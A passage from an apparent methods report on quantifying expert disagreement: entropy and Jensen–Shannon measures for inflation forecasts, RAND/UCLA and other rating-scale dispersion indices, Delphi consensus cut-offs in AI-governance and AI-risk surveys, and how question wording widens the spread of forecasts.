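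They found better support for the shortcut when they compared two surveys. Disagreement in a survey run by the newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston had correlations of 0.81 and 0.85 with uncertainty in the professional survey. But both measures also had correlations of about 0.9 or higher with expected inflation. That would produce a correlation of about 0.8 between disagreement and uncertainty even if the two had no direct connection.

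In 2003, Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind fitted a bell curve to each person's histogram, reported correlations between 0.46 and 0.68, and concluded that disagreement was a better proxy for uncertainty than economists had thought. Rich and Tracy (2006), in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, objected that 21% of respondents put all their probability in one or two bins, which is too few to determine a bell curve. The lower two rows of the table come from their own analysis of surveys from 1968 to 2003. The highest correlation between variances, 0.40, means that disagreement accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in uncertainty. The correlations based on entropy are much higher, and in 2006 they could not say which set to prefer. In the published version, *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* (2010),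 they found little evidence that disagreement is a useful proxy.

In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng proposed an explanation for why the results vary. A forecaster's uncertainty includes shocks that nobody can foresee, such as an oil embargo, and these add to everyone's uncertainty without causing disagreement. Disagreement should therefore be a good proxy for uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast covers a short period, and a bad one otherwise. The table gives little support to the prediction about short periods, since the third-quarter forecasts have the shortest horizon but not the highest correlations.

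A later study of the European Central Bank's similar survey did not support the prediction about stability. Rich and Tracy found that the link between disagreement and uncertainty was too weak to matter, whether conditions were stable or volatile. Uncertainty depended largely on the forecaster, since some were consistently more confident than others, while disagreement depended largely on the date of the survey. If this is true of other panels, a narrow spread in a survey that asks each expert for a single probability is weak evidence that the experts are confident.

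### One expert's entropy and a panel's entropy

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. If an outcome has probability p, learning that it happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information, so an unlikely outcome conveys more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

A forecast that puts everything in one bin has an entropy of 0. An even split between two bins gives 1 bit, and an even split between four gives 2 bits. The economist who puts 20%, 50% and 30% on three bins has an entropy of

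0.2 × 2.32 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 1.49 bits

The same formula can describe a panel. Suppose 8 of 40 economists have a point forecast in the lowest of these bins, 20 in the middle one and 12 in the highest. The shares are again 20%, 50% and 30%, so the entropy is again 1.49 bits, but it now measures how much the economists disagree rather than how unsure one of them is. Rich and Tracy measured uncertainty by the average entropy of the individual histograms and disagreement by the entropy of the binned point forecasts.

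A drawback of entropy as a measure of disagreement is that it does not depend on the order of the bins. If half the panel expects inflation between 2% and 3% and the other half expects between 3% and 4%, the entropy is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the other half expects between 9% and 10%.

The result also depends on bin width. The three imaginary panels from the start of this report show how much. They all have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The bins start at 0%, and an answer on a border goes into the higher bin.

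| Width of bins | Two camps | Lone dissenter | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 2.92 bits |
| 10 points | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 20 points | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 50 points | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

With narrow bins, the evenly spaced panel appears by far the most divided. With 20-point bins, it ties with the two-camp panel, and with 50-point bins, only the panel with one dissenter appears divided.

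This is a practical problem for the professional survey because its organizers have changed the bins several times. The inflation bins were one point wide until 1981, two points until 1991, one point until 2013 and half a point from 2014. If a forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, centered on a border between bins, its entropy is about 1.3 bits with two-point bins, 2.1 bits with one-point bins and 3.1 bits with half-point bins. A chart of the raw figures would show uncertainty falling in 1981 and rising in 1992 and 2014 even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

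Rich and Tracy therefore merged the narrower bins so that nearly all were two points wide. This makes the years comparable, but it may also explain part of the high correlation they found between the two entropies. Suppose every economist's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, and their point forecasts are all within a few tenths of a point of each other. If the forecasts are centered on the middle of a bin, the average individual entropy is about 0.3 bits and the panel's entropy is close to 0. If they are centered on a border between bins, both are about 1 bit. A small change in expected inflation can therefore raise both measures even if the economists' uncertainty and disagreement haven't changed.

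### Jensen–Shannon divergence

A better way to measure disagreement with entropy is to compare the whole forecasts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts:

JS = H(average of the forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)

The decomposition of pooled entropy into average individual entropy and divergence has the same form as the law of total variance, with entropy in place of variance. If all 40 economists assign probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to the same three bins, the pooled entropy and the average individual entropy are both 1.49 bits, so the divergence is 0. If instead each economist is certain of one bin, with 8 choosing the first, 20 the second and 12 the third, the pooled entropy is still 1.49 bits but the average individual entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1.49 bits.

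In the second case, all the forecasters are equally sure, and the entire divergence comes from their expecting different inflation. This also answers the objection that led Rich and Tracy not to split the pooled entropy. They thought the remainder would reflect differences in how unsure the forecasters are, not in the inflation they expect.

The divergence is zero only when all the forecasts are identical, so it can be positive even when the variance of the means is zero. In the earlier example, one expert is certain of 20% and the other gives equal probability to 0% and 40%. The pooled entropy is 1.5 bits and the average entropy is 0.5 bits, so the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum for two experts. For n experts, the divergence reaches its maximum of log₂(n) when no two forecasts overlap, which is about 5.3 bits for a panel of 40.

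The divergence can also be understood as a guessing game. Someone picks an expert at random, draws an outcome from that expert's forecast and announces only the outcome. The divergence is the average number of bits of information the outcome gives about which expert was picked. This is zero if the forecasts are identical, and enough to identify the expert with certainty if the forecasts don't overlap.

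The same gap between two means therefore produces a larger divergence when the experts are more confident. If two bell curves have means of 2% and 3% and standard deviations of one point, they overlap a great deal and the divergence is 0.16 bits. If the standard deviations are a quarter of a point, the divergence is 0.91 bits.

Once two forecasts barely overlap, moving them further apart has almost no effect. With standard deviations of one point, means four points apart give 0.91 bits and means eight points apart give almost exactly 1 bit. The Wasserstein distance, which Clements and colleagues describe in their review, has no such upper limit. It is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one forecast into the other. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, it equals the distance between their means, which is four or eight points in these examples.

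### Results for inflation and growth

In *Uncertainty, information, and disagreement of economic forecasters*, Shoja and Soofi (2017) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence as their main measure of disagreement and applied it to the survey's inflation forecasts. To correct for the changing bins, they divided each entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of bins.

Lahiri and Wang (2019), in *Estimating macroeconomic uncertainty and discord using info-metrics*, argue that this correction worked for the 1980s only by coincidence, because the bins became wider and fewer at the same time. It failed from 2014, when the bins became narrower but their number stayed about the same. They instead fitted a smooth curve to each of 23,867 histograms from 1968 to 2017. This is difficult when a respondent uses only one or two bins, because many curves fit equally well.

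For most individual forecasts, entropy added little information beyond the variance. In a regression, the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of a forecast explained 99.5% of the differences in entropy, with the variance accounting for nearly all of that. The choice between entropy and variance mattered more for measuring disagreement. In some quarters, disagreement between the forecasters' means made up more than 80% of the pooled variance, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence never made up more than half of the pooled entropy. Lahiri and Wang conclude that disagreement is less important when measured with entropy.

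That comparison is less informative than it seems, because the entropy of a smooth curve depends on the unit of measurement. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point has an entropy of about 2.0 bits if the unit is a percentage point, and 5.4 bits if the unit is a tenth of a point. Changing the unit adds the same 3.3 bits to the pooled entropy and to each individual's, so the divergence stays the same. A divergence of 1 bit could therefore be 40% of the pooled entropy with the first unit (1 of 2.5 bits) and 17% with the second (1 of 5.8 bits). The variance shares don't change with the unit. Reporting the divergence in bits is safer than reporting it as a share of the entropy of a smooth curve.

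Lahiri and Wang also use the divergence to measure how much news has arrived. Respondents forecast the same year's growth and inflation in up to eight successive surveys, so the divergence can show how far each person's forecast has moved since the previous quarter. This measure was high in the 1970s, and for growth it jumped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001 and 2008. Changes in the forecasts' means explained most of it, and changes in their variance, skewness and kurtosis explained less than 3%. Because each comparison involves only two forecasts, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, and the largest revisions all cluster at that limit.

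None of these measures shows why forecasters disagree. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026) used the survey to study disagreement about which kind of shock is driving the economy. Two economists might both expect 3% inflation, one because consumers are spending more and the other because energy has become scarce. Disagreement about shocks fell in recessions, but disagreement about the forecast numbers did not. Forecasters who differed from the consensus about the main kind of shock made less accurate estimates of current inflation.

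### Yes-or-no events

An event such as a catastrophe has only two outcomes, so a single probability p is a complete forecast. Its entropy is

h(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The entropy h of a probability is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at 0% and 100%. The divergence between two experts is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their individual entropies.

| Two forecasts | Average forecast | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average individual entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
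|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1% and 99% | 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| One in a million and 1% | 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

The first three pairs have the same average, and the divergence shows clearly how different they are. It works much less well for small probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, but their divergence is only 0.003 bits, about the same as for forecasts of 46.7% and 53.3%. Replacing 0.1% with one in a million makes the ratio a thousand times larger but raises the divergence only to 0.005 bits. Even a forecast of zero would leave it at about 0.005, because the divergence between a small probability p and anything lower is at most about p/2 bits.

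The XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, have a divergence of only 0.008 bits. The starting medians in the adversarial collaboration, 25% and 0.1%, have a divergence of 0.13 bits. The second divergence is larger mostly because the higher estimate is 25% rather than 3%.

The low scores correctly reflect how little one outcome would reveal about which forecaster is better. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%, the event will almost certainly not happen, and its absence would be almost equally likely under either forecast. At 0.003 bits per event, it would take at least 320 similar, independent events to identify the better forecaster with certainty. But the tenfold difference in expected deaths matters for decisions about prevention, and log-odds show it much more clearly.

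Sorting the answers into bins helps only if the bins suit small numbers. With bins ten percentage points wide, a panel whose answers range from one in a trillion to 9% has an entropy of zero. If each bin covers a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, the entropy reflects these differences, though it still doesn't depend on how far apart the occupied bins are.

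## Medical appropriateness panels: disagreement indices for rating scales

Many expert panels rate statements on a scale instead of giving probabilities, and the organizers then have to decide whether the panel agrees. Medical researchers have developed unusually explicit rules for this decision.

The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed their appropriateness method in the 1980s to find out how often patients receive procedures they don't need, or miss ones they do need. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so a panel, typically of nine clinicians, rates a procedure from 1 to 9 for many narrowly described types of patient. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method. A rating of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A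 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the clinician can't judge. Panelists rate at home, meet to discuss their ratings, and then rate again. The moderator does not push them toward consensus.

A median rating of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for a given type of patient, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain", and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". If the panel disagrees, however, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median, so the definition of disagreement can change the panel's verdict.

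### Counting the ratings at each end

Under the classic rule, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. RAND's researchers chose this rule after trying several others, the loosest of which required only one rating in each range.

The rule is hard to adapt to other panel sizes. European researchers required three ratings at each end of the scale for panels of 8 to 10, four for 11 to 13, and five for 14 to 16. Three people are 38% of a panel of eight but 30% of a panel of ten, so the smaller panel needs a larger share of its members at each end to count as divided.

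### A range adjusted for asymmetry

A research group in Madrid therefore developed an index that works for any panel size. It starts from the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, called the interpercentile range (IPR). The group noticed that when the ratings were lopsided, the IPR had to be wider before the classic rule found disagreement. They made the limit depend on how far the center of the range is from 5, the middle of the scale:

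IPR = P₇₀ − P₃₀

IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P₃₀ + P₇₀)/2|

IPRAS stands for "interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry". A panel disagrees if its IPR is larger than its IPRAS. Many studies report IPR divided by IPRAS as a disagreement index, where a value of about 1 or above indicates disagreement. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical panels.

| | United | Divided | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
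| Ratings | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 8 and 8.6 | 2 and 8 | 2 and 4.8 |
| IPR | 0.6 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Distance of center from 5 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| IPRAS | 7.3 | 2.35 | 4.75 |
| Disagreement index | 0.08 | 2.55 | 0.59 |

The skewed panel does not count as disagreeing, but the same range of 2.8 centered on 5 would exceed the limit of 2.35. A skewed panel can count as disagreeing if its upper tail is longer. In *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method*, 28 ratings have a median of 2 and percentiles of 2 and 6. The IPR of 4 is just above the IPRAS of 3.85, so there is no consensus even though the median is low.

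When the center of the range is below 5, the condition IPR > IPRAS is equivalent to P₇₀ > 5.63 + P₃₀/7, where the right-hand side is always close to 6. By symmetry, when the center is above 5, the 30th percentile has to be below about 4. A panel therefore disagrees if roughly 30% of its members are at or below 4 and 30% are at or above 6, which is a smoother version of the classic rule. The Madrid group chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 to reproduce that rule as closely as possible. In an initial test on 5,566 sets of ratings, the index and the rule gave different answers for only 96.

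Fitch and colleagues argue that when the index and the classic rule conflict, the index is usually more sensible. In one of their examples, six of twelve panelists give ratings from 1 to 3, four give 6, and two give higher ratings. Under the classic rule, this does not count as disagreement because only two ratings are in the top region. Under the index it does (3.7 against a limit of 3.63), which better fits such a divided panel.

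Their other example is less convincing. Eight panelists give ratings from 1 to 3, three give 7, and one gives 8. This counts as disagreement under the classic rule but not under the index, because the IPR of 3.5 is below the limit of 3.78. Yet a third of the panel favors a procedure that the rest think does more harm than good. The result also depends on the software. Excel's percentile formula, which the Madrid group used, puts the 70th percentile at 5.8, between the two groups of ratings. Another common method uses only ratings that somebody gave, which makes the percentiles 2 and 7. The IPR is then 5 and the limit is 3.1, so the ratings count as disagreement under the index too.

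A panel can have a low index without meeting the manual's classic definition of agreement, which allows a nine-member panel at most two ratings outside the three-point region that contains the median. The skewed panel has three outside it, so under the classic definitions it neither agrees nor disagrees. *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management*, a study of burn injuries to the airways, instead counts any index below 1 as agreement.

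### Four other indices

Other researchers wanted a score that works on any rating scale and doesn't classify a panel as agreeing or disagreeing. In the formulas below, K is the number of points on the scale and pₖ is the share of experts who choose point k.

**Leik's ordinal dispersion** uses the share of experts at or below each point, Fₖ. For each point, dₖ is either Fₖ or 1 − Fₖ, whichever is smaller:

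D = 2/(K − 1) × Σ dₖ

For the skewed panel, the values of dₖ are 2, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 ninths. They add up to 18 ninths, or 2, so D is 2/8 × 2 = 0.5. The index is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 1 when half the panel is at each end. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, warns that the index's midpoint depends on the length of the scale. A panel spread evenly over all the points scores 0.67 on a three-point scale, 0.60 on a five-point scale and 0.56 on a nine-point scale.

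**Van der Eijk's agreement A** measures how close the ratings come to a single peak, which the standard deviation can miss.

To calculate A, the analyst slices the histogram into horizontal layers. The bottom layer of the skewed panel contains one expert from each of the six occupied points (1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8). The next contains one from each of points 1 and 2, and the last contains the remaining expert at 2. A layer that occupies S points scores

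U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

where U is 1 if the occupied points have no gap between them. Otherwise, the analyst looks at every set of two occupied points and one empty point. If the empty point is between the other two in V of these sets and outside them in T, then

U = ((K − 2)T − (K − 1)V) / ((K − 2)(T + V))

The bottom layer has T = 27 and V = 18, so U is 0.14 and the layer scores 0.05. The other two layers score 0.875 and 1. Weighting each layer by its number of experts gives A = (6 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.875 + 1)/9 = 0.34. A is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for an even spread and −1 for an equal split between the two ends.

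**Tastle and Wierman's consensus** adapts the entropy formula, but takes account of how far each rating is from the mean, μ:

C = 1 + Σ pₖ × log₂(1 − |k − μ|/(K − 1))

It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the panel is split equally between the two ends.

**The Esteban–Ray index** comes from economics, where Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed it in 1994 to measure the polarization of incomes:

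P = c × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |i − j|

If α were zero, the index would be proportional to the average distance between two randomly chosen experts. A positive α (up to about 1.6) gives extra weight to large groups, so the index grows both with the distance between groups and with the number of people who share exactly the same position. Here α = 1, and c is set so that the index runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an equal split between the ends of the scale.

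### Panels that the indices rank differently

The next table adds two more panels of nine experts. In the even panel, each expert chooses a different rating from 1 to 9. In the moderate-camps panel, four experts choose 3 and five choose 7. High values mean agreement for A and C, but disagreement for the other three measures.

| | United | Divided | Skewed | Even | Moderate camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
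| RAND/UCLA disagreement index | 0.08 | 2.55 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Leik's D | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Van der Eijk's A | 0.81 | −0.29 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Tastle and Wierman's C | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Esteban–Ray | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Leik's D shows more dispersion in the even panel than in the moderate camps, but the Esteban–Ray index shows three times as much polarization in the moderate camps as in the even panel. Both results are reasonable, since the even panel has more people at the extremes but no two of its members agree. A and C also conflict, because A shows much more agreement in the skewed panel than in the even one, while C is practically equal for the two.

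The Esteban–Ray index counts experts who answer 8 and experts who answer 9 as different groups. As a result, it ranks the moderate camps above the divided panel, whose camps are further apart. If the 1 in the divided panel became a 2 and the 9 became an 8, the panel's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.61, even though these two experts had moved closer together. An analyst can avoid this by merging neighboring points first, but then has to decide which ones to merge.

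Indices with the same end points can give different values for the same ratings, so they are not interchangeable. The software manual *Calculate Concentration and Dispersion in Ordered Rating Scales* (Ruedin, 2026) includes an example with 1,000 ratings. Leik's D for these ratings is 0.287, while A is 0.194 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1 on which 1 means polarized.

### Consensus labels in a survey on AI governance

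A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously in several rounds, usually showing them the group's answers between rounds. The organizers often declare "consensus" when a certain percentage of the panel gives similar answers. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI governance, which used a variant of the method designed to bring out disagreements. It gives the percentage of answers at each point of the scale, so readers can compare its consensus labels with the disagreement indices.

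Most questions used a five-point scale. The researchers found the two neighboring answers with the largest combined share of responses, and called the consensus high if that share was above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. The table shows three questions that 19 people answered. In the first two, they rated how important a stage in the life of an AI system is for future EU regulation. In the last, they said whether the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI.

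| | Infrastructure and computing power | Social adoption | Regulate infrastructure proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 | 0, 1, 7, 6, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 7, 4 |
| Experts in the most popular pair | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Published consensus label | Medium | Low | None |
| Leik's D | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Van der Eijk's A | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Tastle and Wierman's C | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
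| Esteban–Ray | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On most of the indices, the question with the best label does not have the least disagreement, and only A ranks the three questions in the same order as their labels. Leik's D is identical for the questions labeled "medium" and "none", and their published standard deviations are almost the same (1.18 and 1.17). By both D and C, the experts agreed most about social adoption, which was labeled "low". The percentage rule ignores everyone outside the most popular pair of answers, whether they chose a neighboring answer or the opposite end of the scale.

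The labels also make the differences look larger than they were. In a panel of 19, "medium" differs from "low" by one person and from "none" by three.

Combining neighboring answers can produce consensus between people who would not describe themselves as agreeing. Ojanen and colleagues report high consensus (82%) that severe restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely" in the next few years. That figure combines nine of 22 experts who thought this unlikely with another nine who chose the neutral answer.

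A disagreement index measures disagreement only among the people on the panel. An expert panel firmly rejected relying on industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry took part in that round.

### Do experts put the items in the same order?

All the measures so far take one question at a time. Agreement coefficients instead compare experts' answers across many items. Kendall's W applies when m experts each rank n items:

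W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

To find S, the analyst adds up the ranks each item received, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squares of the differences. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all items have the same total.

Ojanen and colleagues asked 21 experts to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance. They report agreement on several priorities, with transparency, fairness and trustworthiness first and citizen participation last. But the rank totals were 59, 63, 63, 64 and 66, and random rankings would give each aspect an average total of 63. The squared deviations from 63 sum to 26, so Kendall's W is 12 × 26/(21² × 120) = 0.006. Random rankings by 21 people would typically give about 0.05. The order of the totals is therefore no evidence of shared priorities.

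For a ranking of seven emerging issues, W was 0.08, also within the range of chance (p = 0.12). Some respondents had complained that they considered many of the options equally important, and the researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the ratings themselves:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

In the version for numerical ratings, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two experts' ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if ratings of the same item are no more alike than ratings of different items. It can be negative.

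Neither coefficient measures how far apart experts are on a particular question. Suppose one expert rates three risks 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 7, 8 and 9. They rank the risks identically, so W is 1, but they are six points apart on every risk and alpha is −0.55. If one instead rates them 8, 9 and 8 and the other rates them 9, 8 and 9, they are only one point apart on every risk, yet W is 0 and alpha is −0.67. When experts consider all the risks about equally serious, small differences in their ratings can change the ranking. W is useful for deciding which of several risks to tackle first, but a low W does not mean that experts disagree about how serious the risks are.

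### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, which surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Among other things, the experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups are to each of 24 risks and how responsible each group is for addressing them. The main requirement for consensus was that at least 90% of ratings fall within one point of the median.

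That requirement alone is weak. A panel split evenly among ratings of 3, 4 and 5 passes, because every rating is within one point of the median. A panel with 85% of ratings at 4 and 15% at 1 fails, although it shows more agreement on both Leik's D (0.23 against 0.33) and A (0.58 against 0.50). Saeri and colleagues recognized the problem of even splits and also required a certain share of ratings to be exactly on the median. That share is more than 60% in their methods section but more than 50% in a supplementary file, and it is missing from the captions of the consensus charts.

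The rule is also easier to satisfy at the ends of the scale. Suppose experts' underlying opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and each expert chooses the nearest point on the scale. If the curve is centered on 3, 94% of ratings are within one point of the median but only 47% are exactly on it, so the panel fails both versions of the added requirement. If the curve is centered on 5, the figures are 97% and 73%, and the panel passes both. This probably explains part of why the study's experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but a gap in that direction could appear even if the underlying disagreement were the same at both levels.

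They did not apply a consensus threshold to the severity ratings, for which each expert divided 100% among five levels of harm. This was sensible, since a threshold designed for single ratings would have discarded information about each expert's uncertainty.

Critics can fairly object that any cut-off for consensus is a convention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes 57% agreement as "moderate consensus", but Ojanen and colleagues would have labelled that level "none". The RAND/UCLA index also has a cut-off, although *Global learning opportunities within social innovation in health (GLOWS)*, a Delphi study on training, presents it as an alternative to arbitrary cut-offs. The index's constants were chosen to imitate a rule that RAND had selected from several candidates.

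The best argument for cut-offs is that fixing a rule in advance, even a bad one, prevents selective reporting. Without one, the organizers of the European survey could have presented either infrastructure or social adoption as the subject of greatest agreement by choosing an index after seeing the answers. They borrowed their thresholds from an earlier study, which left them less freedom to do this.

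For this to work, the rule should specify whether a threshold means "at least" or "more than". Ojanen and colleagues required more than 80% for high consensus but gave that label to a statement with exactly 80%. The rule should also cover missing answers. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, a study that used the RAND/UCLA index to rate proposals for improving laboratory research, excluded "don't know" answers, so the number of ratings varied by item. If most of a panel says "don't know" and the rest agree, the index will show agreement even though only a minority gave ratings.

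When a panel publishes how many experts chose each point on the scale, the cut-off matters less, because readers can apply any other rule or index. The data from the study of 272 specialists are public, so anyone can check how many of its consensus findings depend on whether the second threshold is 50% or 60%.

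## The same question in different wordings: spread that comes from the survey

People misread survey questions, guess, round, and answer differently on another day. These errors can widen the spread of answers just as disagreement does, and a single histogram can't show how much of the spread comes from each. Every statistic so far is calculated as if each answer accurately recorded what the expert believes.

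### Beliefs plus errors

Suppose each answer is the expert's belief plus a random error unrelated to that belief. Then

Var(answers) = Var(beliefs) + Var(errors)

To estimate the second part, a survey can ask the same people twice. If their beliefs haven't changed, any difference between a person's two answers comes from errors. There are two errors in each difference, so

Var(first answer − second answer) = 2 × Var(errors)

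For example, titotal estimated that the standard deviation within a typical XPT group is about two orders of magnitude, a variance of 4. If the forecasters answered again a month later, and their changes also had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the error variance would be 4/2 = 2, half the measured variance. The standard deviation of beliefs would then be √2, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 26 instead of 100.

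When a survey repeats a question to measure error in the answers, experts who remember their first answer may repeat it, which hides the error, and experts who change their minds look careless. Parallel questions, which ask for the same thing in different words, reduce the memory problem, but only if both versions mean the same thing. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether it pushes everyone's answer up by the same amount, because that leaves the variance unchanged.

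Errors can also hide disagreement about rare events. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes many known biases to people reasoning by the rules of probability but with random noise. In a simple model of this kind, a person judges how likely something is by recalling cases, and misclassifies each case with probability d. Someone who would otherwise say p then says, on average,

(1 − 2d) × p + d

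If d is 5%, a person whose noiseless estimate is one in a million says 5.0% on average, and one whose noiseless estimate is 1% says 5.9%. The noise shrinks their disagreement from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 1.2.

### Percentages or odds

The largest known wording effect on estimates of extinction comes from the public survey that accompanied the XPT, where the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The researchers first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. They then gave the same group ten examples of known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell even more, by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

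The second version changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage than as a frequency such as "1 in 20". To express the same low level of worry, someone might therefore give a lower probability in odds than as a percentage. That fits the direction of the change but hardly explains its size.

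The examples probably had a larger effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the tournament's organizers, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest examples and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" and had no particular number in mind.

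Karger's other example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who professed optimism about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at perhaps 15%. Others would find 15% terrifying, so part of the spread in P(doom) may come from people attaching different numbers to similar levels of concern.

Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised this to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. Karger's institute has been testing formats on events like this, whose true frequency is known. Early results suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

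As of 2024, nobody had tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. They should be less affected, because many experts already have a considered view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even half of it, on a logarithmic scale, would be a factor of almost 900, compared with the factor of eight between the XPT's two groups. If some people on a panel think in percentages and others in odds, their answers could be widely spread even though they disagree very little.

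Asking about frequencies may also reduce the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the broader category it belongs to. This fallacy may have raised ESPAI's estimates for loss of control. *Surprisingly Rational* reviews experiments in which more than 80% of people committed the fallacy in the best-known version of the question, but only 20% to 40% did when the question asked about frequencies.

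### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

In ESPAI, wording changed AI researchers' forecasts by decades. The table shows the median answers for each event and answer format in the 2023 data, which Adamczewski reanalyzed.

| | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% likely within 20 years | 50% likely within 40 years |
| All occupations | 10% likely within 40 years, 50% within 70 | 10% likely within 50 years |

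*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, had already reported an effect of the answer format in every forecasting question and in the pilot studies. The two formats are logically equivalent, so the researchers averaged the results. This gives a compromise forecast, but the individual answers still contain spread that comes from the format.

Differences in question wording can make a typical respondent look like an outlier. For the job of retail salesperson, the median forecast among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. Among people who instead gave the year when they expected the chance to reach 50%, that forecast was later than about 85% of the answers.

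The wording of the event made an even larger difference. In the combined forecasts, machines have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later. Some people dispute this because they think an occupation is more than a list of tasks. If they are right, the two questions are about different events and the gap is not an error. Either way, merging the answers would overstate how much the experts disagree.

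The size of this effect depends on the variance between the wordings. If equal numbers of the respondents who gave years for a 50% chance had answered about tasks and occupations, the difference between those two wordings would make up about 27% of the pooled variance on the logarithmic scale used earlier. By the same calculation, the choice between asking for years or for probabilities would make up about 12% of the variance for tasks.

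Adamczewski recommends merging the two wordings into one headline result, in which the middle half of experts give full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. Much of that range surely reflects the substantial disagreement he takes it to show, but part of it exists because the experts answered different questions.

### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

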